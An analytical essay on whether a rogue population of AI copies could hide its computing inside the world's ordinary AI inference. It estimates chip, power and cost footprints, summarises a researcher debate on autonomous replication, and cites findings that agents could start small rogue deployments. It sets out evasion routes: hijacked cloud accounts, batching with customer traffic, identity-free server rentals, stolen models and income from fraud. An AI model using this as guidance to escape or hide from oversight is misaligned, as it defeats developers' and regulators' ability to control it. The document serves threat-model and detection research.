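# Could a rogue AI population hide its computing inside ordinary AI inference?

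## Inference, compute footprints and the size of the world's AI fleet

A rogue AI population is a set of AI copies that work together without the knowledge or permission of any responsible human. Each copy would need computer chips, which would occupy a building, draw electricity and cost money. Researchers have therefore asked whether the population's use of computing would reveal it. The answer depends largely on what the world's other AI chips are doing. If most of them run trained models for customers, a rogue population would be doing the same kind of work.

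### Training and inference

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what output it produces from a given input. Training means adjusting those numbers using data. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, which can range from a one-line answer to hundreds of steps taken over several hours by an AI agent, a model that works on a task by itself using software tools.

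Training and inference mostly use the same specialised processors, which perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. They differ in how the work is spread over the chips. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, is a single job in which thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. The consultancy Deloitte notes that such a run can last weeks and is very sensitive to small interruptions, and that developers have mostly kept all the servers for it in one building or on one campus. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes estimates of the world's AI computing. An inference request is a small job by comparison. One server or rack of servers can answer it without help from the rest of the data centre,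 and the chips' operator can send the next request to a different city.

Rules on computing developed around training because the largest runs are few, each ties up a great many linked chips for weeks, and a company has to plan and pay for it in advance. This gives regulators something definite to ask about. As Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips*, several governments impose requirements on models trained with more than a specified amount of computing. Inference, by contrast, consists of many small requests, none of which comes anywhere near such a threshold.

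The boundary between training and inference has since become less clear. After pre-training, developers now put models through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters according to how the attempts scored. Producing those attempts is essentially inference. Deloitte, relying on a post by Nvidia, puts the total computing for post-training at 30 times that of the original training, and the computing for long step-by-step reasoning at more than 100 times that of a simple request. Nvidia sells the chips and benefits from high estimates, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Post-training also tolerates interruption better than pre-training does, and developers can shift it between sites. Part of what companies count as training therefore looks much like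 inference from outside the building.

### What a compute footprint consists of

The compute footprint of an AI population consists of the chips, electricity, network traffic and payments needed to run it. Suppose that a population occupies 10,000 H100 chips, a round number chosen for illustration. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment draws about 1,450 watts per installed H100, so the population would draw about 14.5 megawatts before cooling. Renting the chips at $1.30 to $1.60 an hour each, the range that Epoch AI takes from price surveys of August 2025, would cost between $114 million and $140 million a year. It would cost more today, since hourly prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

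That cost would be very large for most criminal groups but small for the AI industry. It is less than 1 percent of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. The number of AI copies the 10,000 chips could support depends on the size of the model and how many requests each chip handles at once.

### Where a population could run

A rogue AI population could most directly run on the hardware of the company that built the model, where the parameters are already stored and nobody has to buy anything. The same chips also run the company's research experiments and serve its customers' requests. Developers control these chips but seldom own them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Control is less clear when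 cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from chips that the clouds run themselves, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control in those cases.

A population could instead run on a cloud company's capacity through a customer account that it either rented or hijacked from a legitimate customer. A renting population needs an income, whereas a hijacking one leaves its victim with an unexplained bill. ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) describes companies that gather chips from several clouds and sell inference on them as a service. One of these, Fireworks AI, processes 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day for more than 10,000 customers. The company that owns a given chip may thus know the reseller but not the person or program using the chip.

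The remaining possibility is privately held hardware, meaning servers that a business, a university or an individual has bought outright. Deloitte puts the price of a box with about eight high-end chips at $300,000 to $500,000, and that of a rack with up to 72 at $3 million to $5 million. The 10,000 chips in the example would mean 1,250 boxes costing $375 million to $625 million, so a large population on private hardware would need a lot of money or would have to occupy machines that other people had bought. Deloitte expects businesses to spend more than $50 billion on such equipment in 2026. Phones and laptops would add little capacity, since their AI processors can manage only short, single-step requests. The population would also need a model to run, which could be a stolen copy or an open-weight model, one that anyone with enough chips can run because its developer has published the parameters.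 No cloud company would see the work, but the electricity supplier would still meter the power it used.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested seven frontier models on the skills an AI would need to move onto other people's hardware, and reported the results in *RepliBench*. None of the models could perform every component of autonomous replication, but on 15 of 20 kinds of task the best one had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. All seven models are now well over a year old.

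Who might notice a hidden workload depends on where it runs. The hardware's operator has telemetry (readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use) and usually customer records. A verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator or a foreign government, that checks what the operator's chips are doing. It normally checks them against a declared workload, which is the work the operator says they are doing. Two measures matter for a monitor built for either party: the detection rate, which is the share of prohibited workloads it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate workloads it flags. False alarms become more of a burden as the fleet grows because there is more legitimate work to trigger them.

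### The size of the fleet

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured in peak 8-bit operations per second. Newer chips count for more than one H100-equivalent each. The TPUv7, the seventh generation of Google's in-house AI chip, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them add about 2.3 million to the total.

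Chips start running some time after they are sold. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the typical delay between sale and operation is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. The gap is this large because the total stock roughly tripled during the year.

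These estimates have wide margins. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) but not smaller makers, and most of its uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two. It does not subtract chips that owners have retired, though Epoch AI thinks retirements have a small effect. Real performance can also differ from the peak operations in a chip's specification. Units vary between publications too. Epoch AI elsewhere gives roughly 20 million as the number of physical chips the five designers had shipped by late 2025, which is close to the H100-equivalent total only by coincidence.

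Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips, then equivalent to just over 15 million H100s, alone drew more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that.

Epoch AI's mid-2026 analysis *Largest AI Data Center* gives a newer world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, and compares it with the 5.2 million operating at the large sites it lists. The world total fits the sales figures well, since chips sold by the end of December would mostly have been running by the end of March if installation takes three months.

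Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of what all five designers had sold in total by the end of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the world's stock to grow two- to threefold over the year, which would bring cumulative sales to 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of December.

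A rogue population of 10,000 H100s would have made up one in 1,200 to 1,600 of the chips operating at the end of 2025 and about one in 2,000 by March 2026. It would make up one in 4,000 to 6,000 of the chips sold by the end of 2026. To keep its share, the population would have to grow as fast as the industry.

Even this may understate the change. Peak operations are a poor guide to how many AI agents a fleet can run, because inference also depends on memory and on how quickly chips pass data to one another. When Epoch AI included these factors, it found that the world's capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

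Five large cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI fleet at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Use was more dispersed, with the five best-equipped AI developers probably running less than half of the fleet between them.

### How much of the fleet runs inference

Published estimates of when inference comes to dominate AI computing differ by most of a decade, though writers on the subject often assume it already does. The figures below come from Deloitte, ABI Research, McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* and Epoch AI.

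| Source | What it counts | Inference compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | "All compute", with no unit | One third in 2023, half in 2025, two thirds in 2026 |
| McKinsey | Power demand of the world's data centres | 20.9 against 23.1 gigawatts in 2025; 93.3 against 62.2 in 2030 |
| ABI Research | Power capacity for inference workloads | 2 gigawatts in 2026, 46 in 2035; ahead of training from 2033 |
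| Epoch AI | Computing that one developer, OpenAI, uses | About half in 2025, a smaller share in 2024 |

Deloitte's two-thirds figure is the most quotable but has the weakest support. Deloitte took the series from Rodrigo Liang's January 2025 article for the World Economic Forum. The values for 2025 and 2026 were therefore forecasts when they first appeared, and Deloitte adds no method of its own.

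Using a model of data-centre demand, McKinsey estimates that inference accounts for 47.5 percent of AI power demand in 2025 and will account for 60 percent in 2030. It expects inference to grow by 35 percent a year and training by 22 percent. At those steady rates, inference would overtake training in about 2026. McKinsey's text says only that this will happen by 2030, so its forecast is closer to Deloitte's than it first appears. Power is an imperfect measure of computing because older chips do less work per watt.

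ABI Research's 2033 date is the outlier, and it almost certainly covers only part of AI inference. ABI Research puts inference at 2 gigawatts in 2026, about a tenth of McKinsey's figure for 2025. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing for inference, which would be nearly half of ABI Research's total. The ABI Research article concerns companies that sell inference services to businesses, and it divides the work into categories such as text generation and code generation, so its forecast is of little use for estimating the whole fleet.

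Epoch AI's estimate deserves the most weight because it rests on reported figures for an actual company, but it covers only that company, OpenAI. At Anthropic, Epoch AI finds that research and training made up most computing expenses in 2025. OpenAI's inference share also depends on whether it includes Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models from its own chips. Epoch AI's high estimate is that this work uses computing equal to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. All of it is inference, so including it would raise the inference share from about 50 percent to about 60 percent.

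The other half of OpenAI's computing goes to research and development. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 most of this share went to research and experiments, and a smaller part to final training runs, the giant runs that the first rules targeted. A search for unauthorised inference inside a developer's fleet would therefore have to distinguish it from many kinds of legitimate internal jobs as well as from customer traffic.

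The evidence is even weaker outside the leading developers. A good part of Google's and Meta's chips run recommender systems, the models that choose which advertisements and posts a person sees. In mid-2025, analysts remarked in passing that these systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's chips. Running a recommender is also inference, but it is very different from running a language model. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown of the rest, but names smaller language-model companies, open-weight models, and systems for images, biology and robotics as likely users.

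The premise that inference uses most AI compute is therefore too strong for 2025, when the best-supported figure is about half, and plausible but unproven for 2026. Whether inference exceeds half matters less than the debate over it might suggest. If inference took half of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, it used 6 to 8 million of them, or 600 to 800 times the 10,000 chips in the example's rogue population. The open question is whether a rogue population large enough to matter would stand out against inference on that scale, or whether anyone could find it only by accounting for all inference at once.

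## Why a large rogue population might be easy to see

A large rogue population might be easy to see because its projects would need so much labour. Competing with AI companies, running a large criminal enterprise or overpowering human institutions would take a human organisation many thousands of people. An AI population would have to supply that labour by running copies, so the more work it did, the more chips it would need and the more evidence it would leave.

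An operator can use this kind of evidence without understanding the AIs. If an operator finds 5,000 chips busy with work that no customer or employee ordered, the discovery is important even if nobody can understand the outputs. A model needs chips to produce any text, including text that misleads its reader.

### How many chips a population needs

A language model writes its output one token at a time. Tokens per second therefore measure both how fast a copy works and how much a chip can do, and the size of the footprint follows from three numbers:

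chips = copies × tokens per second per copy ÷ tokens per second per chip

A population of 100,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, which is faster than a person can read, would write 5 million tokens a second. If one H100 can produce 1,000 tokens a second, the population would need 5,000 H100s, or about 0.03 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025.

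These 5,000 chips would draw about 7 megawatts before cooling and cost $57 million to $70 million a year at August 2025 rental prices. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 supported 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and at that ratio the population would need 5.6 megawatts. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the H100 now brings in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, so the population would probably also occupy fewer than 5,000 physical chips.

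The figure of 1,000 tokens a second per chip is a round assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The size of the model matters most. In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk, an AI safety researcher, made a rough calculation for a model with 10 trillion parameters that uses a quarter of them for each token. The model is far too big for one server, so he spread it over 20 servers with eight H100s each. For every token, each server must pass about 32 kilobytes of intermediate results to the next. A connection of one gigabyte a second can carry that for 30,000 tokens a second, which Wijk halved to 15,000 to allow for imperfect use. That works out to 94 tokens a second per chip, so 100,000 copies would need about 53,000 chips. Wijk warned that he had done the calculation hastily and might have made a mistake.

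In Wijk's example, the chips work at 20 to 25 percent of their peak speed. At a similar fraction of peak, an H100 would produce 1,000 tokens a second for a model that uses 250 billion parameters per token, so the example implies a model of about that size. A model a tenth as large could in principle produce ten times as many tokens on the same chip.

Batching matters almost as much as size. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory, but with batching it can use each read for many requests at once. For example, a server with eight H100s can read a model with 250 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, about 100 times a second. If the server handles one request at a time, it produces about 100 tokens a second, or 12.5 per chip. If it runs 160 copies together, each writing 50 tokens a second, it produces 8,000 tokens a second, or 1,000 per chip. A population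 that could not batch its work would therefore need 80 times as many chips to produce the same output.

| Model and way of running it | Tokens per second per chip | Chips for 100,000 copies | Share of 16 million | Chips for 300 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion parameters per token, batched | 10,000 | 500 | 0.003% | 2 |
| 250 billion, batched (the worked example) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
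| 2.5 trillion, batched (Wijk's calculation) | 94 | 53,000 | 0.3% | 160 |
| 250 billion, one request at a time | 12.5 | 400,000 | 2.5% | 1,200 |

All four rows assume 50 tokens a second per copy. Halving that speed halves the number of chips. Raising it can take more chips than the formula gives, because a server can run each copy very fast only by batching fewer copies together.

The formula also leaves out reading and waiting, which have opposite effects on how many copies a chip can run. It counts the tokens a copy writes but not those it reads, and an agent working through long documents or program code may read much more than it writes. Long documents also take up memory, which leaves room for fewer copies in a batch. But an agent spends part of its time waiting for a web page to load or a program to finish, and other copies can use the chip in the meantime.

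Only the most wasteful of these cases uses more than 1 percent of the world's chips, and every share in the table halves if the number of chips doubles. Even 100,000 copies would not stand out as a share of the world total. The argument that a rogue population would be easy to see therefore has to rely on much larger populations or on the records of whoever owns the chips it uses.

### Karnofsky's estimate

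Some arguments about AI takeover involve much larger populations. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run with the computing used to train it. He took his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing such an AI would need based partly on the human brain, and he assumed the AI would arrive in about 2036. On his figures, training takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky put this at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

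One reader objected that a developer might have spent all its money on training and have none left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that if the project proved transformative, at least as much money as was spent on training would probably be available to run them.

An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so by this estimate 300 million copies would keep about 16 million H100s running at full speed all year. That is the whole world's operating fleet at the end of 2025. At a quarter of peak speed they would need 64 million, more than the industry is likely to have sold by the end of 2026. A population of this size would take up most of the world's data centres, so it could not be a small, unexplained remainder in one of them.

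Karnofsky was nevertheless not very reassured by the size of these populations, because he expected companies to create them deliberately for profit. The chips would run the copies with their owners' approval until the copies began to act against those owners, so an inventory of chips would not reveal a problem. This seriously limits the argument that a population doing a lot of work would be easy to see, since a large computing footprint is suspicious only if nobody authorised the computing.

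Karnofsky also thought that a fairly modest amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house a very large population. The formula supports this, since under the worked example's assumptions 100,000 copies would fit in one mid-sized building with a 7-megawatt supply. His own figure of 10¹⁴ calculations a second also gives 20 copies per H100, but only if the chip runs at its theoretical peak. At a quarter of peak, the population would need 20,000 chips.

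### Who would miss the chips

The owner of a data centre is much better placed to notice a rogue population than anyone looking at world totals. Chips are scarce, and the companies that use them are paying a great deal to get more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That was more than Anthropic had spent on all its computing in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

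At these prices, somebody is waiting for almost every chip. If a rogue population took over 5,000 of them, a researcher's experiment would start late or a customer's requests would take longer, and the people affected would have reason to ask why. The population in the worked example would take up about 1.7 percent of Colossus 1, up to 0.5 percent of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025 and 0.3 percent of OpenAI's.

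A company is less certain to notice a loss of half a percent. It could if its records assign every chip to a job and every job to a person. If it only monitors whether its services are fast enough, it could easily mistake the loss for normal variation. Outsiders could not detect the loss from published figures. Epoch AI estimates only that Anthropic probably had 1 million H100-equivalents or more, and the uncertainty in that estimate is far larger than the amount of computing the rogue population would use.

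The scarcity argument also applies mainly to stolen computing. A population that rents its chips pays the cloud company for them, so the company loses nothing. The customer's identity or the source of its money could still give the population away. High prices would limit the size of a population that rents or buys chips, rather than exposing it.

### The exchange on autonomous replication

AI safety researchers discussed these points in 2024. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who worked at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a Paris AI safety organisation, argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024) that AIs able to copy themselves between machines and adapt to attempts at removal were a neglected danger. He thought the main question was whether an AI could pay for its own chips. If a chip costs a dollar an hour and an AI can steadily earn more than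 that, it can keep renting more chips and the population grows exponentially. Segerie expected the growth to level off eventually, but he thought the population would still be almost impossible to eradicate because it would need to survive in only one place to spread again.

Batching makes Segerie's condition easier to meet than it sounds. If 20 copies shared a chip, each would have to earn only 7 to 8 cents an hour at 2025 prices, or about 10 cents after the 2026 price rises.

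Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed with him. Ngo argued that such AIs would operate at the fringes of society while people constantly tried to find them and shut them down. To remain important, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing. Once they were spending large sums, they would have to deceive the police and the public. Ngo thought superintelligent AIs could manage all this, but not AIs at or slightly above human level.

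Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that rogue AIs would have an enormous supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has ever had. Ngo answered that the more labour they have, the easier they are to detect and shut down. He conceded that it would be hard to stop AIs from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing.

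Greenblatt doubted that last step because authorities would have to control who buys and rents ordinary servers with eight H100s, which he expected to be difficult. He estimated that the parameters of a very large model might take up 5 terabytes when compressed, which would fit on 8 to 12 such servers. Renting them would cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.3 million a year at 2025 prices. At the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of 2 million such servers, so an order for a dozen would hardly attract attention by its size.

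Wijk sided with Greenblatt. He said that many chips were already in private hands with no record of where they were, and that sellers and landlords asked customers for very little identification. If some countries tightened their rules, others might loosen theirs, perhaps to attract AI talent frustrated by the new controls. Another participant said they had rented three eight-H100 servers the week before without any identity check. This is only one person's experience from 2024. Supply has become much tighter since then, but that does not necessarily make sellers check customers more carefully.

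Wijk argued only that people might find it hard to shut down every rogue AI of roughly human ability, even with a concerted effort. He compared the task with eliminating insurgent groups and hacker networks. He did not expect rogue AIs to obtain 5 percent of the world's chips, which would have been about 800,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. He thought that the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as manufacturers and governments became more careful with new chips.

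Ngo and Wijk disagree less than it first appears, because Ngo is mostly talking about whether a rogue population could become large, and Wijk about whether anyone could get rid of the last small one. Another participant claimed that AIs good at hacking might control more computing than the AI companies, since they could take over most of the internet. This is hard to believe of AI chips. Most machines on the internet are of little use for running large models, and the owners of the useful chips would notice if they lost most of them.

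A different comment gave an economic reason to expect rogue populations to be small. Companies will run AI agents for profit and rent more chips as long as the agents earn more than the chips cost. This competition drives down the price of AI work and drives up the price of chips until little profit is left. A rogue population selling honest services would then struggle to earn enough to grow. The argument does not apply to a population that lives on theft or fraud, which Ngo thought was the hardest source of income to stop.

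According to Ngo, detection becomes likely once a rogue population spends millions of dollars on computing. At 2025 prices, $1 million rents about 70 to 90 H100s for a year. By the formula, these could run roughly 1,400 to 1,800 copies of the model in the worked example, but only 130 to 170 copies of Wijk's much larger model. Ngo's threshold is a guess, and he does not say who would do the detecting.

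People would also have to act on what they detected. Segerie replied to Ngo that they might not try, because measures against rogue AIs would also hinder useful ones. Karnofsky had a similar worry about a population that was visibly gathering resources while the full extent of the threat remained unclear.

### Whether danger needs many copies

The case for visibility assumes that a dangerous population must be large and fast. This is its weakest premise, and it holds best for a population trying to outdo the AI companies at their own research. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its computing had been growing about fourfold a year. A population with 5,000 chips would have 0.3 percent as much computing as OpenAI and would fall further behind each month. To keep up, it would have to become one of the largest users of computing in the world.

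A rogue population could get around this, however. One participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that AIs good at hacking could steal the companies' improved models instead of developing their own. Greenblatt was most concerned about a period in which the companies had agreed to slow down because the risks had become obvious. A rogue population would not be bound by the agreement and could catch up with less computing. Ngo replied that a world able to organise such a slowdown could also cut off most of the computing available to rogue AIs. Greenblatt thought cutting off the computing would probably be harder than organising the slowdown. He suggested that quite powerful rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20 percent less likely to work.

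Other kinds of harm need much less labour. Small teams of people break into computer networks, steal money and blackmail companies, and AIs of similar skill would not obviously need 100,000 copies to do the same. Even Karnofsky's conclusion may not depend on his numbers, since a later critique of his estimate disputed the need for so many copies but still found an AI takeover plausible.

On the assumptions of the worked example, a population of 300 copies would need 15 H100s, or two ordinary servers. These would draw about 23 kilowatts before cooling, cost $180,000 to $225,000 a year to rent at 2025 prices, and make up one millionth of the world's operating fleet. Because the copies do not sleep, they would work as many hours a week as about 1,260 full-time employees. With Wijk's far larger model, 300 copies would need 160 chips, or one in 100,000 of the world's fleet, and cost about $2 million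 a year.

A rogue population can also use fewer chips if its work can wait. A job that takes 5,000 chips one week would take 50 chips about two years. The population needs many chips at once for work that is both large and urgent, such as responding to an attempted shutdown or keeping up with a rival.

Small populations are also the most plausible on current evidence. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue population, which it calls a rogue deployment. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information on how they monitored those models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to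 start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring measures.

The second half of that finding gives the optimists some support, because if a small population cannot survive a determined search, defenders do not need to spot it from its electricity use. But METR's assessment covered a period that ended in March 2026, and METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could also withhold information from publication and leave the exercise unannounced, although METR stands by its conclusions.

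If a few hundred copies are enough to do serious harm, the size of the footprint is not a useful warning. A cloud company could not pick out two servers by their power use or their rent, so an investigator would have to look at what the copies were doing, whom they were paying and which systems they had entered. The argument from labour still implies a limit on growth. A population would have to double more than eight times to go from 300 copies to 100,000, and each doubling would require more chips and more money. Even at 100,000 copies, its 5,000 chips would stand out only if an observer could tell them from all the others running inference.

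## Why ordinary inference might hide it

A chip does the same work for a rogue copy as for a customer. People who think a rogue population could hide in ordinary inference can also argue that its share of all inference will shrink as the AI industry grows, and that it will look like any other customer if it pays its bills. If they are right, a monitor that tracks only the amount and kind of computing people use would miss the population.

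### The same operations and an ordinary bill

To write a token, a chip multiplies the model's parameters by numbers that represent the text so far. It does the same kind of calculation for a forged invoice as for a real one. A population that hijacked a developer's servers or bought access to a commercial model would use the same parameters as the customers. A server could also batch the population's requests with those of customers, so that the population used a small part of many chips without fully occupying any of them.

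Reading the requests would help to detect the population, but not always. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that the script for a fraudulent phone call may sound much like harmless telemarketing. The population's computing would stop resembling ordinary inference if it pre-trained its own model.

The population's bill might not look unusual either. Fireworks AI, which sells inference, handles up to 1.5 billion tokens a day for its average customer. A population of 300 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second nonstop, would write 1.3 billion tokens a day. A population of 100,000 would write 432 billion, nearly 3 percent of the company's traffic. The company would know about an account that large but might not know that no human was behind it.

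Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, are more hopeful that inference sellers could spot rogue AIs. They interviewed 14 specialists in AI security, cybersecurity and open-source investigation about how to detect AIs outside human control. They argue that because a few cloud companies run most advanced models, every reasoning step of a highly capable agent has to pass through one of those companies. They call this the most reliable detection point currently available, and they would also check for unusual bills and purchases of computing.

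Traffic to an inference seller is a good clue when it comes from a machine whose owner does not use AI, but a weaker one on a network full of legitimate agents, which send the same kind of traffic to the same companies. It also would not reveal a population running an open-weight model on private hardware, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see less of agents that run locally. Such a population would lose little ability, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models only four months behind the best closed ones.

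### How the share shrinks

The 100,000 copies in the worked example need 5,000 H100-equivalents, or one in 3,200 of a fleet of 16 million. Suppose that the fleet triples every year. Suppose also that efficiency triples, meaning that the same chip can do three times as much work of the same quality. After *t* years:

share = (5,000 ÷ 3^t) ÷ (16 million × 3^t)

After two years, the population needs about 560 H100-equivalents out of a fleet of 144 million. Its share of the fleet falls 81-fold to one in 259,000, because the fleet grows ninefold and efficiency improves ninefold. The population's power draw before cooling falls from 7 megawatts to 0.8, and its yearly rent falls from $57–70 million to $6–8 million if hourly prices stay at their 2025 level.

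This assumes that legitimate users fill the extra capacity. They seem likely to, since Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of inference.

Assuming that the fleet triples each year slightly overstates its growth. Epoch AI has estimated that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022, but quarterly additions are now growing only about 2.5-fold a year, so the stock's growth must slow towards that rate. If additions keep growing at this rate, the stock will multiply by about 2.7 in 2026 and 2.6 in 2027, which would take an operating fleet of 16 million to about 110 million. Epoch AI's latest one-year measurement, 2.6-fold growth, is consistent with this projection.

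*Compute Forecast*, an older projection published with AI 2027's detailed scenario of AI progress, put growth in compute at 2.25-fold a year. This combined a 1.35-fold improvement in chips with a 1.65-fold increase in their production. The split matters because the count of H100-equivalents already includes better chips, so an efficiency rate that also included them would count the improvement twice.

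### How fast inference is getting cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring efficiency separately from hardware. It uses the cost of running language models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025 to estimate how the price of a given score changed. Among the models that offered the best value, that price fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

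Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, on which competing sellers should earn only thin margins. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. A gain of about threefold a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

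Threefold is therefore a fair but uncertain central estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a 3.22-fold result for the science test, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Epoch AI reports that the cost of inference at fixed performance has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Epoch AI's figures include the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They are also based on prices per token, which overstate the saving when a newer model writes more tokens to reach the same answer.

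| Fleet growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | H100-equivalents needed after two years | Share of the fleet | Fall in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 560 | 1 in 259,000 | 81-fold |
| 2.6 | 3.22 | 480 | 1 in 224,000 | 70-fold |
| 2 | 1.54 | 2,100 | 1 in 30,000 | 9-fold |
| 3 | 6.75 | 110 | 1 in 1.3 million | 410-fold |
| 2.6 | none | 5,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 7-fold |

The best current estimates, in the second row, barely change the original answer. The last row matters because the threefold gain includes the benefit of switching to newer models. A business can switch freely, but a rogue population would have to replace its own members with different AIs, which might not share its aims, or train a smaller version of itself. If it did neither, it would gain only from better software for running its existing model, and its share would fall by a factor of 7 to 70.

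The world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than its H100-equivalents, so newer chips may lower the share further. But multiplying 4.6 by 3.22 would probably count some gains twice. Gundlach and colleagues deducted only about 1.3-fold a year for hardware, so their threefold figure already includes any further help new chips gave inference.

Training efficiency is measured separately, by the computing needed to build a model of a given quality. Tadepalli cites an estimate that this computing halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, which is similar to the figure for inference. However, most of the gain in training appears only in large runs. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular improvements. They could account for a 6,930-fold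 gain between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. They suggest that for a very small run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware.

For a population that only runs existing models, the relevant figure is the one for inference. More training can lower that figure by producing models that need less computing to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference computing tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training. A rogue population would struggle to do that much training, but AI companies can, and if they publish the parameters, anyone can use the resulting model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that smaller and cheaper models will quickly match today's best ones.

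### Harm on very little computing

Some harms need far fewer than 5,000 chips. Puri's January 2026 paper concerns human attackers who use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach an average score of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. This is faster than the threefold gain in efficiency, but size is a looser measure, since a small model may have to write more to reach the same answer. Puri also acknowledges the suspicion that developers tune their models to such tests.

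Puri then estimated the computing for four kinds of campaign, using past cases to set their size:

- fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees of one company
- 65,000 posts by a network of automated accounts during the Brexit debate
- about 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail
- phone fraud in which a cloned voice answers in real time

For each campaign, Puri measured the computing needed to produce one piece of text, speech or imagery on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and scaled it up to the whole campaign. Thousands of emails or posts could vary in length and come from models of different sizes, so Puri repeated the calculation many times with different assumptions. Puri then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for omitted work, such as researching the victims.

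For every campaign, a single V100 or high-end Apple desktop chip could handle much of the estimated range. Ten V100s would cover even the upper estimates, and Puri found that they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. Their combined rated computing power is roughly that of one H100.

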